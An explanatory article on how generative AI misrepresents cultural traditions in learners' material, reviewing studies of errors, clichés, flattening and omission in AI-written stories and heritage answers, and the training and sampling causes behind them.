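# How generative AI misrepresents cultural traditions in material for learners, and how this is measured

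## Heritage teaching material and what it means to misrepresent a practice

Generative AI is software that produces text or pictures from a typed request, called a prompt. Teachers, pupils, museums and publishers use it to write and illustrate lessons, stories, recipes and craft instructions about cultural traditions. Some of this material misrepresents the tradition, meaning that people who know the practice judge it wrong, implausible, clichéd or oversimplified. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

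In March 2025, a research team used either ChatGPT or Gemini to write a maths puzzle for fifth graders (ten- and eleven-year-olds) in Honolulu. The puzzle was about how many pineapples three children, Malia, Leilani and Kai, each picked on a farm outside the city. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, showed it to public school teachers on Oʻahu during workshops on checking AI output, and most found it offensive. Some said that pineapples kept turning up in what AI wrote about Hawaiʻi, although the fruit does not represent the people who live there. They would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as *kalo* (taro).

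The objection is based on history. According to Flux Hawaii's *Pineapple Hawaii*, a marketing team built a brand campaign for the export trade while labourers worked the plantations, and the fruit soon appeared on travel brochures, magazine covers and posters. Edge Effects' *In Hawaiʻi, Plantation Tourism Tastes Like Pineapple* traces the Dole business back to a family of missionaries who set out in 1840 to convert Native Hawaiians. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Pineapple Season, But Does Your Fruit Come From Hawaii?* notes that the industry has since shrunk and other countries now grow more pineapples than Hawaiʻi, but many Americans still associate the fruit with the state. To a teacher who knows this history, the pineapple in the puzzle is an advertising symbol of the children's home and a reminder of its colonisation.

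The puzzle also has no answer. Let *k* be the number of pineapples Kai picked. Leilani then has 2*k* and Malia 2*k* + 4, so

5*k* + 4 = 28, which gives *k* = 4.8.

As the puzzle is written, Kai would have picked 4.8 pineapples. Changing the total to 29 gives whole numbers (5, 10 and 14). A teacher anywhere could find and correct this error without noticing that the puzzle is also biased. Some Hawaiʻi teachers at one workshop also saw no bias in it.

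### What counts as heritage

The usual definition of intangible cultural heritage comes from Article 2 of UNESCO's *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003). It covers the practices, representations, expressions, knowledge and skills, along with associated objects and places, that communities, groups and sometimes individuals "recognize as part of their cultural heritage". The article lists five domains: oral traditions, including language; performing arts; social practices, rituals and festivals; knowledge about nature and the universe; and traditional crafts. It excludes anything incompatible with international human rights instruments.

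A dance is heritage in the Convention's sense only if the community it belongs to regards it as heritage, however accurately a ministry or museum describes it. Tradition bearers, the people who practise a tradition and pass it on, are therefore best placed to judge how it is depicted. This doesn't settle what happens when they disagree. Hawaiian teachers told Zhao and colleagues that the reading of a proverb depends on who taught the person explaining it, so the first thing to ask about a source is who taught its author.

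Article 2 also states that communities constantly recreate their heritage in response to their surroundings and their history. Material that shows a living practice only in an old form is therefore inaccurate, even if every object in the picture once existed. The treaty also counts passing heritage on through formal education as a way of safeguarding it. Under Article 13, states should respect customary practices that govern access to particular parts of a heritage. Some knowledge is restricted, meaning that a community's own rules allow only certain people to see, tell or use it.

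### How a prompt becomes a text or a picture

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini, writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It splits the prompt into tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers set by training the model to predict an enormous collection of existing writing and then training it further, or fine-tuning it, on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

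This loop does not include looking anything up in an encyclopaedia or consulting a tradition bearer. Some products add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use while it writes, and many newer models work through intermediate steps before they answer. In the basic procedure, though, the model does not have to solve for *k* before it puts a number such as 28 in a puzzle. The number can appear because numbers of about that size are likely at that point in similar puzzles.

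Many image generators start from random visual noise. In training, developers add noise to captioned pictures and adjust the program until it can estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, guided by a numerical version of the prompt. Other generators build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Both methods have to fill the whole frame. A sentence about a wedding can omit the bride's clothes, but a picture of her has to show them. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves open from patterns in its training pictures.

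### Error, cliché, flattening and omission

An error is a false detail about the practice. One Oʻahu teacher used ChatGPT to organise a year's worth of *moʻolelo*, the stories through which Hawaiians hand down their culture, and found that it had mixed up two stories about the demigod Māui. The class had read how he found the islands, but the output described how he caught the sun. Someone who has the right story can check for this kind of error quickly.

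A cliché, meaning here the overuse of markers by which outsiders know a culture, is harder to identify because each detail may be correct. Farmers do grow pineapples in Hawaiʻi, and one puzzle about them in a varied book would hardly matter, but repetition makes them a cliché. Another teacher reported that generated images of Hawaiʻi always contained people in hula skirts, whether or not the prompt asked for them. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) describes harms of this type as visible only in the aggregate, when a system repeatedly ties a group to the same attributes. A reviewer who sees one worksheet at a time may therefore miss them.

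Flattening replaces distinct local practices with one generic version. If a pupil asks about the wedding customs of one valley and gets a composite of weddings from across the country, the answer looks complete and confident, but the valley's own customs are lost. Engelmann and Susser describe a closely related failure they call erasure, in which a system gives a group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, and over time the first group's distinctive features are lost. They class erasure as a form of omission, but flattening should be kept separate from omission because a flattened answer also puts something false in place of what it leaves out.

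Omission is when generated material leaves out a community or practice, or includes a statement that no information about it exists. A teacher who had read generated accounts of how the United States took over Hawaiʻi asked where the perspective of Queen Liliʻuokalani, the kingdom's last monarch, was. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong date or a grass skirt, which readers can see on the page, because they must already know what should have been included.

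Material can avoid all of these faults and still be disrespectful. An exact description of a ceremony that a community reserves for initiated members, for example, gives offence because it is exact. Engelmann and Susser make a related point using an older analysis of image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce of the time, but they also reinforced the idea of who belongs in which job. Engelmann and Susser conclude that accuracy is the wrong final standard. Drawing on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, they ask instead whether a depiction lets members of a group take part in society as peers. They add that many groups have no fixed boundary or agreed self-image against which to check a portrayal.

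That last argument is strongest for opinions and values, which vary widely within any large group. It is weaker for a craft or a dish, where practitioners can often identify a missing step or a wrong tool. Engelmann and Susser still treat inaccuracy as a useful sign that something may be wrong. In teaching material, inaccuracy has to be more than a sign, because a lesson that misdescribes a practice has failed as a lesson, whether or not it lowers anyone's standing.

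### Harm to a group's standing, and why learners are a special case

Researchers on fairness in computing distinguish two ways a system can harm a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) defines an allocational harm as unfairly depriving people of important opportunities or resources, such as a job, a loan or housing. A representational harm occurs when a system's output affects what people think of a group, and so the group's standing in society. According to *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), allocational harm is immediate and fairly easy to count, while representational harm spreads over years and is often a root cause of later denials of resources.

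An AI tool that cannot write usable Hawaiian causes an allocational harm, because it denies a service to a school that teaches in Hawaiian. The harm from repeated pineapple puzzles is representational, because they may teach children to see their home the way it is marketed to tourists. Some material can cause both kinds of harm. Teachers in Hawaiʻi complained that standardised test questions mentioned snow days and basements, which their pupils had never come across. Such questions fail to represent the pupils' world, and they also cause an allocational harm if a confused child loses marks.

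Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does, such as produce a stereotype, from the effect on people, and use the word "harm" only for the effect. Counting clichés in a thousand generated lessons therefore measures the system's behaviour. Finding out whether the lessons gave pupils a lower or less accurate opinion of anyone requires studying the pupils.

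The effect is likely to be larger in a classroom than elsewhere. An adult can dismiss a silly paragraph about their own region, but a ten-year-old meeting a tradition for the first time has little to compare the paragraph with, and the teacher's choice of it serves as a recommendation. Teachers in the Oʻahu workshops trusted themselves to spot a bad output but worried about their pupils, who, as one put it, "are just believing whatever they see". This is teachers' testimony, without any measurement of the children, but it is plausible and consistent with how school affected children's ideas of Native Americans long before AI.

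### Textbooks before AI

The education researcher Sarah Shear and her colleagues examined American states' social studies standards, which set out what pupils should learn, and found that they rarely cover Indigenous peoples after 1900. Of the standards from 2011 to 2013 that mentioned Indigenous peoples, about 87 percent concerned earlier periods, she said in Learning for Justice's *How State Standards Represent Indigenous Peoples*. In UW Bothell's *A research study goes viral and goes to the White House* (2023), she summarised the story pupils are taught, in which Native people have cordial relations with the settlers, then stand in the way of westward expansion, and then disappear. Jeffery (2021), writing from the Navajo Nation in *Why Do Native People Disappear From Textbooks After the 1890s?*, said that many students are surprised to learn that Native peoples still exist. Such complaints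 have continued since chatbots arrived. In *The Native American Story Isn't Only in the Past* (October 2026), Lankford asked schools for something better than a yearly feather craft project or a Thanksgiving lesson.

Printed textbooks have also contained errors, and some have stayed in use for years. In *Textbooks in Far Northern California High Schools in 2007–2022*, Gellman (2024) examined *The American Vision*, a 2007 history textbook. On page 62, the young Pocahontas throws herself between Captain John Smith and his executioners, and later marries a colonist who announced that they had fallen in love. A short item on page 397, drawn from nineteenth-century journals, debunks the rescue and describes the marriage as forced, but nothing connects the two passages. In 2022 the book was still in use at a high school on the Hoopa Valley reservation, where more than 80 percent of the students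 are Native American. Gellman found some improvement in a 2019 book by two of the same authors, which did more to assert that Native Americans are present.

State-approved textbooks in Europe omitted Roma, stereotyped them and treated them as a single group before pupils could ask a chatbot about them. The Council of Europe's *The Representation of Roma in European Curricula and Textbooks* (2020) examined 869 approved history, civics and geography textbooks and found that 289, a third, mentioned Roma. In Bulgaria, where Roma make up nearly a tenth of the population, 16 of 76 books did. When Roma were mentioned, it was often as a percentage in a population table or as victims of genocide. Some books also repeated clichés. A Polish textbook told pupils that Roma "love singing and dancing" and asked whether they had ever met any, as if no child in the class could be Roma. The same passage described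 Roma as one people with one set of customs, although they include many groups, among them Sinti, Calé, Kaale and Romanichals.

AI increases the quantity of teaching material and the speed at which it can be made. A textbook takes years to produce and serves thousands of classes, while a teacher can generate a worksheet in the break before a lesson and a different one the next day. *Generative AI and the Narrative Turn in Digital Cultural Heritage Education* (Economou, Antoniou and colleagues, 2025), an outline for a conference panel that reports no data, contrasts this "instant" synthesis with the slow scholarship on which heritage teaching has traditionally relied. The speed has a real benefit for teachers, because one in Honolulu can ask for local examples to replace those about snow days, and several of the Oʻahu teachers wanted such examples.

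However, generated material goes through fewer checks. A state-approved textbook has passed through authors, editors and an approval process, although that process still let the Pocahontas story through. A generated worksheet may have only one reader before the class sees it, and that reader may not know the tradition. Some of the workshop teachers had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, when the researchers showed them a generated picture that got it wrong.

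A generated text also has no named author whose training or community a reader could look up, so Hawaiian teachers who ask whose student is speaking have no answer. Nor does it have editions, as a textbook does. A critic could cite page 62 of *The American Vision*, and the history teacher at Hoopa Valley, who knew what was in his book, replaced parts of it with photocopied chapters from other works and eventually wrote his own textbook. Two classes that send an AI system the same prompt can receive different mistakes, and correcting one worksheet doesn't make mistakes in the next one less likely.

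## The kinds of error in generated text about traditions

Identifying the mistakes that recur in generated text requires a large set of texts and readers who know the places described. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used both to study AI-written stories set in India. Neighbouring regions there differ in language, food, dress and ritual, so a story can seem right for India in general but be wrong for the town where it is set.

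The researchers first had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhoods and daily life in the home regions of 24 readers. Nine readers discussed the stories in groups of three, and the other fifteen marked up stories on their own. The researchers derived seven categories of misrepresentation from their comments. The readers all came from one academic institution and their average age was about 24, so older people, who often know a ritual best, had little influence on the categories.

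### Seven categories of misrepresentation

A cultural inaccuracy is a false detail about a practice, object or belief. One story described *khakhra*, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. Another described stalls selling chicken tikka and naan beside the Golden Temple, the Sikh shrine in Amritsar. A reader explained that serving meat there would violate religious custom and could upset visitors. Both mistakes have the same label, but the second would be more serious in a lesson because it could offend a Sikh family, whereas the first is a small error about a snack.

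Factual errors are those that anyone could check in a reference work. One generated story praised the agricultural prosperity of Latur, a district in Maharashtra that a reader described as prone to drought. In a story about Kathmandu, the local economy was based on barter, with apples traded for grain and wool for spices, and a reader asked whether the story was set in the Middle Ages.

Linguistic errors include bad spelling and grammar, as well as words that are wrong for the relationship or setting. In one story, the women of a family apply turmeric paste under the direction of "Phuphaji (aunt)", but a *phuphaji* is an uncle, the husband of one's father's sister. Logical errors are places where the plot doesn't make sense, such as when a school bus conductor hands a child a paper ticket, or a girl visits her local temple and meets its priest, Father Thomas. Readers can catch some of these,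 like the 4.8 pineapples in the Honolulu puzzle, just by reading carefully. The Father Thomas error is harder to catch for a child who doesn't yet know that "Father" is a church title.

Unlikely scenarios, clichés and oversimplifications may contain nothing false. One story described the streets of Pune decorated for a single wedding, which is possible, but a reader from the city wanted to know how rich the couple were. One cliché was a meal in Amritsar that combined *rajma chawal* (kidney beans and rice) with *sarson ka saag* (mustard greens) and flatbread. People there eat all of these, but not usually in the same meal. Another was the smell of filter coffee in a South Indian home. A reader pointed out that many people there prefer tea. One participant concluded from such details that "the writer is not from India".

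Oversimplification is similar to flattening. A story about a wedding in Kolkata used "rangoli", a label known across India, for the decorative art that people in the city call *alpana*. Another story mentioned "Kolkata fish curry", although the city has many fish dishes with their own names. A third described Carnatic music, the classical tradition of South India, coming from a Kerala temple, but a reader said the music that belongs there is *sopanam*.

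These categories overlap. Bhagat and colleagues classify a story in which Rajasthani pupils wear festival dress to school as a cliché, but it could equally count as an unlikely scenario or a cultural inaccuracy. The totals for individual categories are therefore less reliable than the overall total.

The list also has no category for omission, since readers who highlight passages can't highlight something that isn't there. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of illustrated AI stories with five African communities, has one for stories that feel generic because expected details are missing. It also has a separate category for substitution, where markers from another community replace those of the community in the story. Bhagat and colleagues put such cases under cultural inaccuracy, and their guidelines give the example of a sari from Tamil Nadu presented as traditional in Andhra Pradesh.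 A separate label would let researchers check whether the replacements usually come from larger or better-known groups, a pattern Engelmann and Susser call erasure.

### 540 stories and their readers

For the main test, Bhagat and colleagues generated 540 stories with six models, all released in 2024 or 2025. Two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four were free to download: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Aya 32B, which its developers designed for use across languages and cultures. In each prompt, the researchers gave a place and a situation, such as a market visit, a wedding or a tourist's stay with a family, and asked for about 1,000 words.

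The annotators were 108 native residents of 71 cities, towns and villages. Each received five stories set in a place they knew, some in English and some in their own language. The stories covered 14 languages in total. After an hour's training, the annotators highlighted passages containing errors, assigned each to a category and wrote down their reasons.

The annotators marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.42 per story or about one every five sentences. About 88 percent of the stories contained at least one. A story about Onam, a festival in Kerala, included a dance called "Onam Ottam" that imitates a galloping horse, but the annotator noted that Onam has no such dance. Another story began a Meitei wedding, in the north-eastern state of Manipur, with the feast that usually ends it. Both details would look convincing on a worksheet elsewhere in India. Most of the cultural inaccuracies concerned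 social practices like these, while the factual errors tended to concern geography. Mistakes about food were also common, and mistakes about history and kinship were less so.

The number of marked passages varied most with the language of the story. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 percent more marked passages than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with less digital text, including Marathi, Odia and Punjabi, had about four times as many as those in English. Most of the increase came from linguistic errors, but cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second.

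Bhagat and colleagues attribute that fall to thinner content. The stories in Indian languages mentioned fewer culturally specific items, which are words or objects tied to a culture, such as a dish, a garment, a ritual or a kinship term. On these averages, a class taught in Marathi would get stories that are worse written and contain less of its own culture, yet a reviewer who counted only cultural inaccuracies would prefer them to the English ones.

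The size of the place also mattered, though less. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants had a median of one more marked passage than stories set in cities of a million or more, and the pattern held for every model except Aya 32B. The researchers tested place and language separately, so some of the gap might come from the languages of the small-town stories. Language probably does not explain the whole gap, because the weaker languages mainly added linguistic errors, while smaller places mainly added cultural inaccuracies and factual errors. A plausible reason is that less has been written about small towns, although the same models could answer most direct questions about details of this kind.

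### Error counts and thin stories

The results for the six models show that a plain count of errors can mislead. The last column gives the annotators' average rating, from 1 to 5, of how relatable the stories were.

| Model | Marked passages per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
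| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

By marked passages, Llama 3.3 comes first. By the share of cultural items it got wrong, it drops to fourth. To see why, let *N* be the number of cultural items in a story and *p* the share of them that are wrong. The number of wrong items is then roughly *N* × *p*:

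Llama 3.3: 45.7 × 0.086 ≈ 3.9

Gemini 2.5 Pro: 87.1 × 0.045 ≈ 3.9

Llama's result is a little higher than its 3.5 marked passages because one passage can contain several items, and because multiplying averages gives only an approximation. The two models made about the same number of mistakes per story, but Gemini's stories each had about 83 correct details and Llama's about 42. If Llama had included as many items as Gemini at its own error rate, about 7.5 of them would have been wrong.

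A model can therefore reach a low error count in two ways. It can get more details right, which lowers *p*, or mention fewer details, which lowers *N*. In the extreme case, a story in which a girl goes to a market, buys some vegetables and walks home contains no errors but teaches nothing about the place. A publisher who chose a model by error count alone would partly be selecting for stories like this. The share of wrong items is a better guide, but it should be reported with the item count, because a story that mentions only one garment and names it correctly also has an error rate of zero.

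Bhagat and colleagues say a model can fail by writing generic text with few cultural elements or by filling the text with wrong ones. They suggest that Llama 3.3 tended towards generic text, but their figures support only the weaker conclusion that its stories were short. Llama and Gemini both averaged 2.1 cultural items per sentence, which implies stories of about 22 sentences for Llama and 41 for Gemini. Gemma had the fewest items per sentence, at 1.1.

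Some models did better than others on both detail and accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most items and the lowest share wrong, while Qwen 3 and Aya had fewer items than GPT-4.1 and more marked passages.

The annotators' ratings also suggest that a story's quality depends on more than the number of errors. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 scored the same for relatability, although Gemma's stories had nearly 50% more marked passages. Across all the stories, the correlation between marked passages and relatability was −0.27, where −1 would mean that more errors always went with a lower rating and 0 would mean no relation. Stories with more errors tended to be rated less relatable, but most of the variation in the ratings had other causes.

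The item counts also have weaknesses. GPT-4.1, one of the models under test, did the counting. More importantly, even 87 correct items, such as dishes and garments, don't guarantee that a story reflects life in a place. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found that a program could sort AI-written stories by culture almost perfectly, but did much worse once the cultural vocabulary was masked. Much of what tied those stories to a culture was apparently vocabulary that a writer could replace without changing the plot.

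### What the annotators had to look for

The 88 percent figure is the share of stories in which a local reader looking for faults found at least one. It is not the share containing a falsehood, because annotators were asked to mark anything wrong, awkward, out of place or clichéd, and their guidelines included the caveat that "not all of them are errors or mistakes". Some of the marks were minor or debatable. One annotator corrected the height of a temple from 200 to 216 feet, and another thought it unlikely that a teenager would spend hours meditating.

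Only one person judged each of the 540 stories, since 108 people judged five each. Another resident might have accepted the filter coffee or caught something the first reader missed, so the study can't show how often two residents would have agreed. It also included no stories by human authors. The same annotators might have marked several passages in a Delhi writer's story about a village in Odisha, so the results can't show how much worse the models are than the outsiders who have long written such material.

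The prompts probably raised the total as well. They specified little more than a place, and Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that richer prompts might change the proportion of errors. A model has an easier task when a teacher pastes in a description of the local festival. Some prompts also came with a stock plot that even a human writer would struggle to keep free of clichés. One asked for a story about a teenager who feels cut off from their roots until a school project on a legendary hero changes something. Another set elders who trust in tradition against people with a modern, logical method.

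### Short answers about heritage

Teachers and museums also need explanatory text, such as lesson notes, captions and answers to pupils' questions. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested answers of this kind in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*. Heritage professionals chose keywords, GPT-4o turned them into questions, and the professionals corrected the results. The final 1,066 questions covered topics including customs, monuments, conservation, museum display and heritage law. They asked for facts, opinions, inferences or explanations. One asked about the dispute over which traditional style of dress came first, the Korean *hanbok* or the Chinese *hanfu*.

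The researchers asked five small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B, Baichuan2-7B, Yi-6B and Mistral-7B) each question ten times and limited the answers to 70 words. They used "value misalignment" broadly, for anything from a wrong date to a one-sided account of colonial history, and distinguished eight types. The table gives an example of each type from the study and the type's average severity, as rated by the heritage professionals on a scale from 1 to 5.

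| Type | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Detail inaccuracy | A wrong end date for the Western Zhou period in an answer about Chinese bronzes | 4.47 |
| Cultural misunderstanding | A cross on ancient Kongo pottery read as heaven and earth instead of the cycle of life and reincarnation | 4.06 |
| Premature certainty | The Japanese island of Okinoshima presented as a Palaeolithic site, on which archaeologists have not agreed | 3.88 |
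| Selective narration | Praise for the removal of a Confederate statue, without the opposing view | 3.82 |
| Historical bias | An American museum "purchased" its Benin Bronzes, with little about how British forces looted them | 3.47 |
| Knowledge gap | No answer on how China protected its heritage in the Republican era | 3.18 |
| Cultural reductionism | Song and Ming dynasty statues of Buddhist saints contrasted only as "spirituality" and "humanity" | 3.18 |
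| Contextual irrelevance | General remarks in reply to a question about two specific ancient city sites at Chang'an | 2.76 |

Over 65 percent of the answers had at least one of these faults. The rate varied by topic, from 30 percent for one model's answers about cultural landscapes to around 90 percent for questions on how museums, performances and festivals present heritage. For intangible heritage, which includes folklore, customs and beliefs, the rate ranged from 46 percent with Mistral-7B to 90 percent with Llama-3-8B.

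GPT-4o made the first round of judgements, using examples that people had already labelled. It was confident about roughly 30 percent of the answers, and the professionals checked a sample of those. They judged the remaining 70 percent themselves, in two rounds with different people, and settled disagreements by discussion, so each of these answers had more scrutiny than a story with a single annotator. Bu and colleagues give the size of this team as 17 in one place and 13 in another. The judges were scholars and heritage specialists, who are not necessarily tradition bearers. They can say whether an answer matches the academic consensus on Kongo symbols, but people who use the symbols may not recognise the explanation.

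The overall rate also combines faults that a teacher would treat very differently. "Knowledge gap" covers both invented answers, which mislead a class, and admissions of not knowing, which a careful teacher would want. This type accounted for 41 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers on intangible heritage, and the published figure doesn't separate the two. The example for selective narration is also debatable, since some readers would see no fault in an answer that supported removing the statue.

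The choice of models and questions also limits the result. All five models were small even when they were new, and the paper links to their base versions, which are not fine-tuned to follow instructions. If Bu and colleagues tested those versions, some of the vague or off-topic answers may reflect the lack of fine-tuning more than weak cultural knowledge. Most of the questions concerned Asian heritage, and the researchers acknowledge that they covered Africa, Latin America and Indigenous communities poorly.

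### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, people who knew the subject objected to most of what the models wrote. The two percentages, 88 and 65, are not comparable because one is for long stories read by local residents and the other is for 70-word answers from much smaller models.

The findings are most consistent on wrong details, such as who wears what or which event comes first. Cultural inaccuracy was the most frequent category in the English stories. In the answers about intangible heritage, detail inaccuracy was the most frequent type for four of the five models, affecting between a quarter and a third of their answers. The professionals also rated it the most severe of the eight types. Knowledgeable readers can correct these mistakes more easily than the other kinds.

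Both teams treat generic text as an error in itself, but the evidence that it is common in writing about living traditions is weaker than Bu and colleagues' overall results suggest. Contextual irrelevance was the most frequent type of error across all their questions, but on intangible heritage it affected only 4 to 6 percent of answers from four of the models and 22 percent from Llama-3-8B. The high overall rate comes largely from other topics, such as conservation planning and the institutions that manage heritage.

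Models also differed greatly within each study. The average number of marked passages in the Indian stories ranged from 3.5 to 7.8 depending on the model, and the worst model's rate of faulty answers on intangible heritage was nearly double the best one's. A figure for how often AI misrepresents traditions therefore means little unless the model is named, and neither study's figures can be applied to models released since.

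Premature certainty, historical bias and selective narration have no counterpart in Bhagat and colleagues' seven categories, probably because a short story rarely has to explain a scholarly dispute or how an object reached a museum, whereas lesson notes often do. An answer about the Benin Bronzes can get every date and place name right and still leave a class believing that the museum's purchase fully explains how the bronzes got there.

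## Why models produce these errors

A model can get a cultural detail wrong because its training never supplied the right one, or because it learned the right one and still produced something else. Either could explain why a teacher who asks a chatbot for a story about a wedding in Pune, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, gets one like GPT-4's, with streets decorated for a single couple. Preventing the mistake requires knowing the cause, since a missing fact has to come from outside the model, while a better prompt may be enough to bring out a fact the model already learned.

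Two of the likely causes, the training texts and the later tuning, are in place before the teacher types a request. The others are the wording of the request, its language and the way the software picks each word of its reply.

### Few texts about most practices

A model's account of a Pune wedding depends on what its training texts contained about such weddings. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, because the developers keep the texts private. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, therefore used OLMo-7B, a small model with a public training collection. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture probably eats or wears, for 110 cultures, and then searched the collection for texts linking each food or garment to the culture. For each pair they calculated

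contribution score = texts that link the item to the culture ÷ all texts that mention the item.

An item counted as memorised for a culture if it scored far higher for that culture than for others. By this test, 46 percent of the foods and 26 percent of the garments were memorised. Cultures that appeared often in the training texts had more memorised items, and some that appeared rarely had none. When an item was not memorised, the model had often produced a word that fits almost anyone, such as "t-shirt", or another culture's item, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

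This evidence is correlational. The researchers counted texts, but they didn't retrain the model with more material on the rare cultures to see whether its answers improved. They also studied whole nationalities, so applying the result to Pune or a nearby village assumes that the same pattern holds within a country. Bhagat and colleagues found more errors in stories set in smaller places, which fits the same explanation but is also correlational.

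Who wrote the training texts may matter as much as how many there are. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, suggest that a model trained mostly on American material will associate "fjord" with the Disney film *Frozen* and with cruises, while one trained on a local Norwegian newspaper might associate it with ferries, bridges and factories. They infer this from how training works, since they had no access to the training texts and could not check who wrote them.

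### The likelier word

In this example, the model has written "Across his forehead the groom wore a" and must now produce a noun. At a Marathi wedding, the bride and groom wear *mundavalya*, strings of beads or flowers tied across the forehead. A *sehra*, a veil of flowers that hangs over the groom's face, is a north Indian custom that is much better known elsewhere. The probabilities in this table are invented and, for simplicity, cover only three possible words.

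| Next word | Invented probability | After a temperature setting of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| *sehra* | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| *mundavalya* | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| garland | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely words. It raises each word's probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Bhagat and colleagues used *T* = 0.7 for their stories. In this example, that setting lowers the local word's share from one story in four to one in five, and software that always chose the most likely word would never produce it. The model still gives the local word some probability, and might well produce it if asked directly what a Marathi groom wears on his forehead.

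Each choice also affects the next one. After a model writes *sehra*, other north Indian details become more likely, and a whole story set in Pune can end up describing north Indian customs. Using the local word doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One of the stories from Bhagat and colleagues' early survey mentioned *mundavalya*, but described them on a wedding guest instead of the bride or groom.

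The way the software works explains why likely words crowd out unlikely ones, but it is less certain why a particular word is likely. The foods and garments that appeared most often in OLMo-7B's training texts also appeared in its output for the most cultures, which again is a correlation. But *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found at least one of the same 11 words, including character names, places and professions, in 88.3 percent of 20,000 stories from four current models. It reports that these words are uncommon in published English literature and that their prevalence in the available training data can't explain why the models use them so often.

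### Tuning and the range of answers

Before releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then adjust it towards answers that raters prefer. The raters can be people or other AI models. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of a standard version of the second step:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × *e*^(*β* × rating).

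The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and *β* sets how strongly the tuning favors words with higher scores. Suppose raters find *sehra* slightly more natural and score it 0.1 higher than the other two words. With *β* = 10, the share of *sehra* in the invented example rises from 60 to 80 percent and that of *mundavalya* falls from 25 to 12 percent. With *β* = 30, the shares are 97 and 2 percent, so a mild preference has almost removed the local word.

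Raters may well prefer answers that an untuned model is already likely to give. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour such answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. For example, a rater who has never attended a Marathi wedding has no reason to object when a description of one includes a *sehra*.

Experiments on open models show that tuning can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. For creative writing, the number fell from 6.9 before tuning to about 2.6 afterwards. An AI judge also rated the tuned models' stories better than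 the untuned model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, so developers have a good reason to accept the loss of variety.

Narrow training examples, rather than raters' preferences, are sometimes the main cause of lost variety. One version of Olmo 3 learned to reason step by step by imitating two other AI models, and this stage alone removed 62 percent of the original variety, averaged over 15 kinds of task. The preference stage removed only another 4 percent. In a version trained on broader examples, the two stages removed 38 and 23 percent. Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports cases in which a model's answers were more varied than the material it was meant to match.

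Stories also become more alike in structure. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of a larger OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. Human writers alternate between staying on a topic and jumping to a new one. The untuned model's continuations varied 8 percent less in this way than the human endings, and the fully tuned model's varied 22 percent less.

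Tuning may also make other answers hard to get, even on request. Dierking and colleagues tuned three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over loyalty to the group. As training went on, the models increasingly failed to give the other side's answer when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer that was. Commercial tuning mixes many aims and is rarely this one-sided, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

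These experiments provide evidence that tuning narrows a model's range. None of them counted cultural markers, so the claim that a narrower range leads to a more clichéd portrayal of a Pune wedding is an argument they did not test. Narrowing would not reduce accuracy if the model settled on the correct ornament.

### English patterns in other languages

A teacher might write a request in Marathi and expect the model to choose customs that match the language, but this can fail. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", as an American would expect. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct there.

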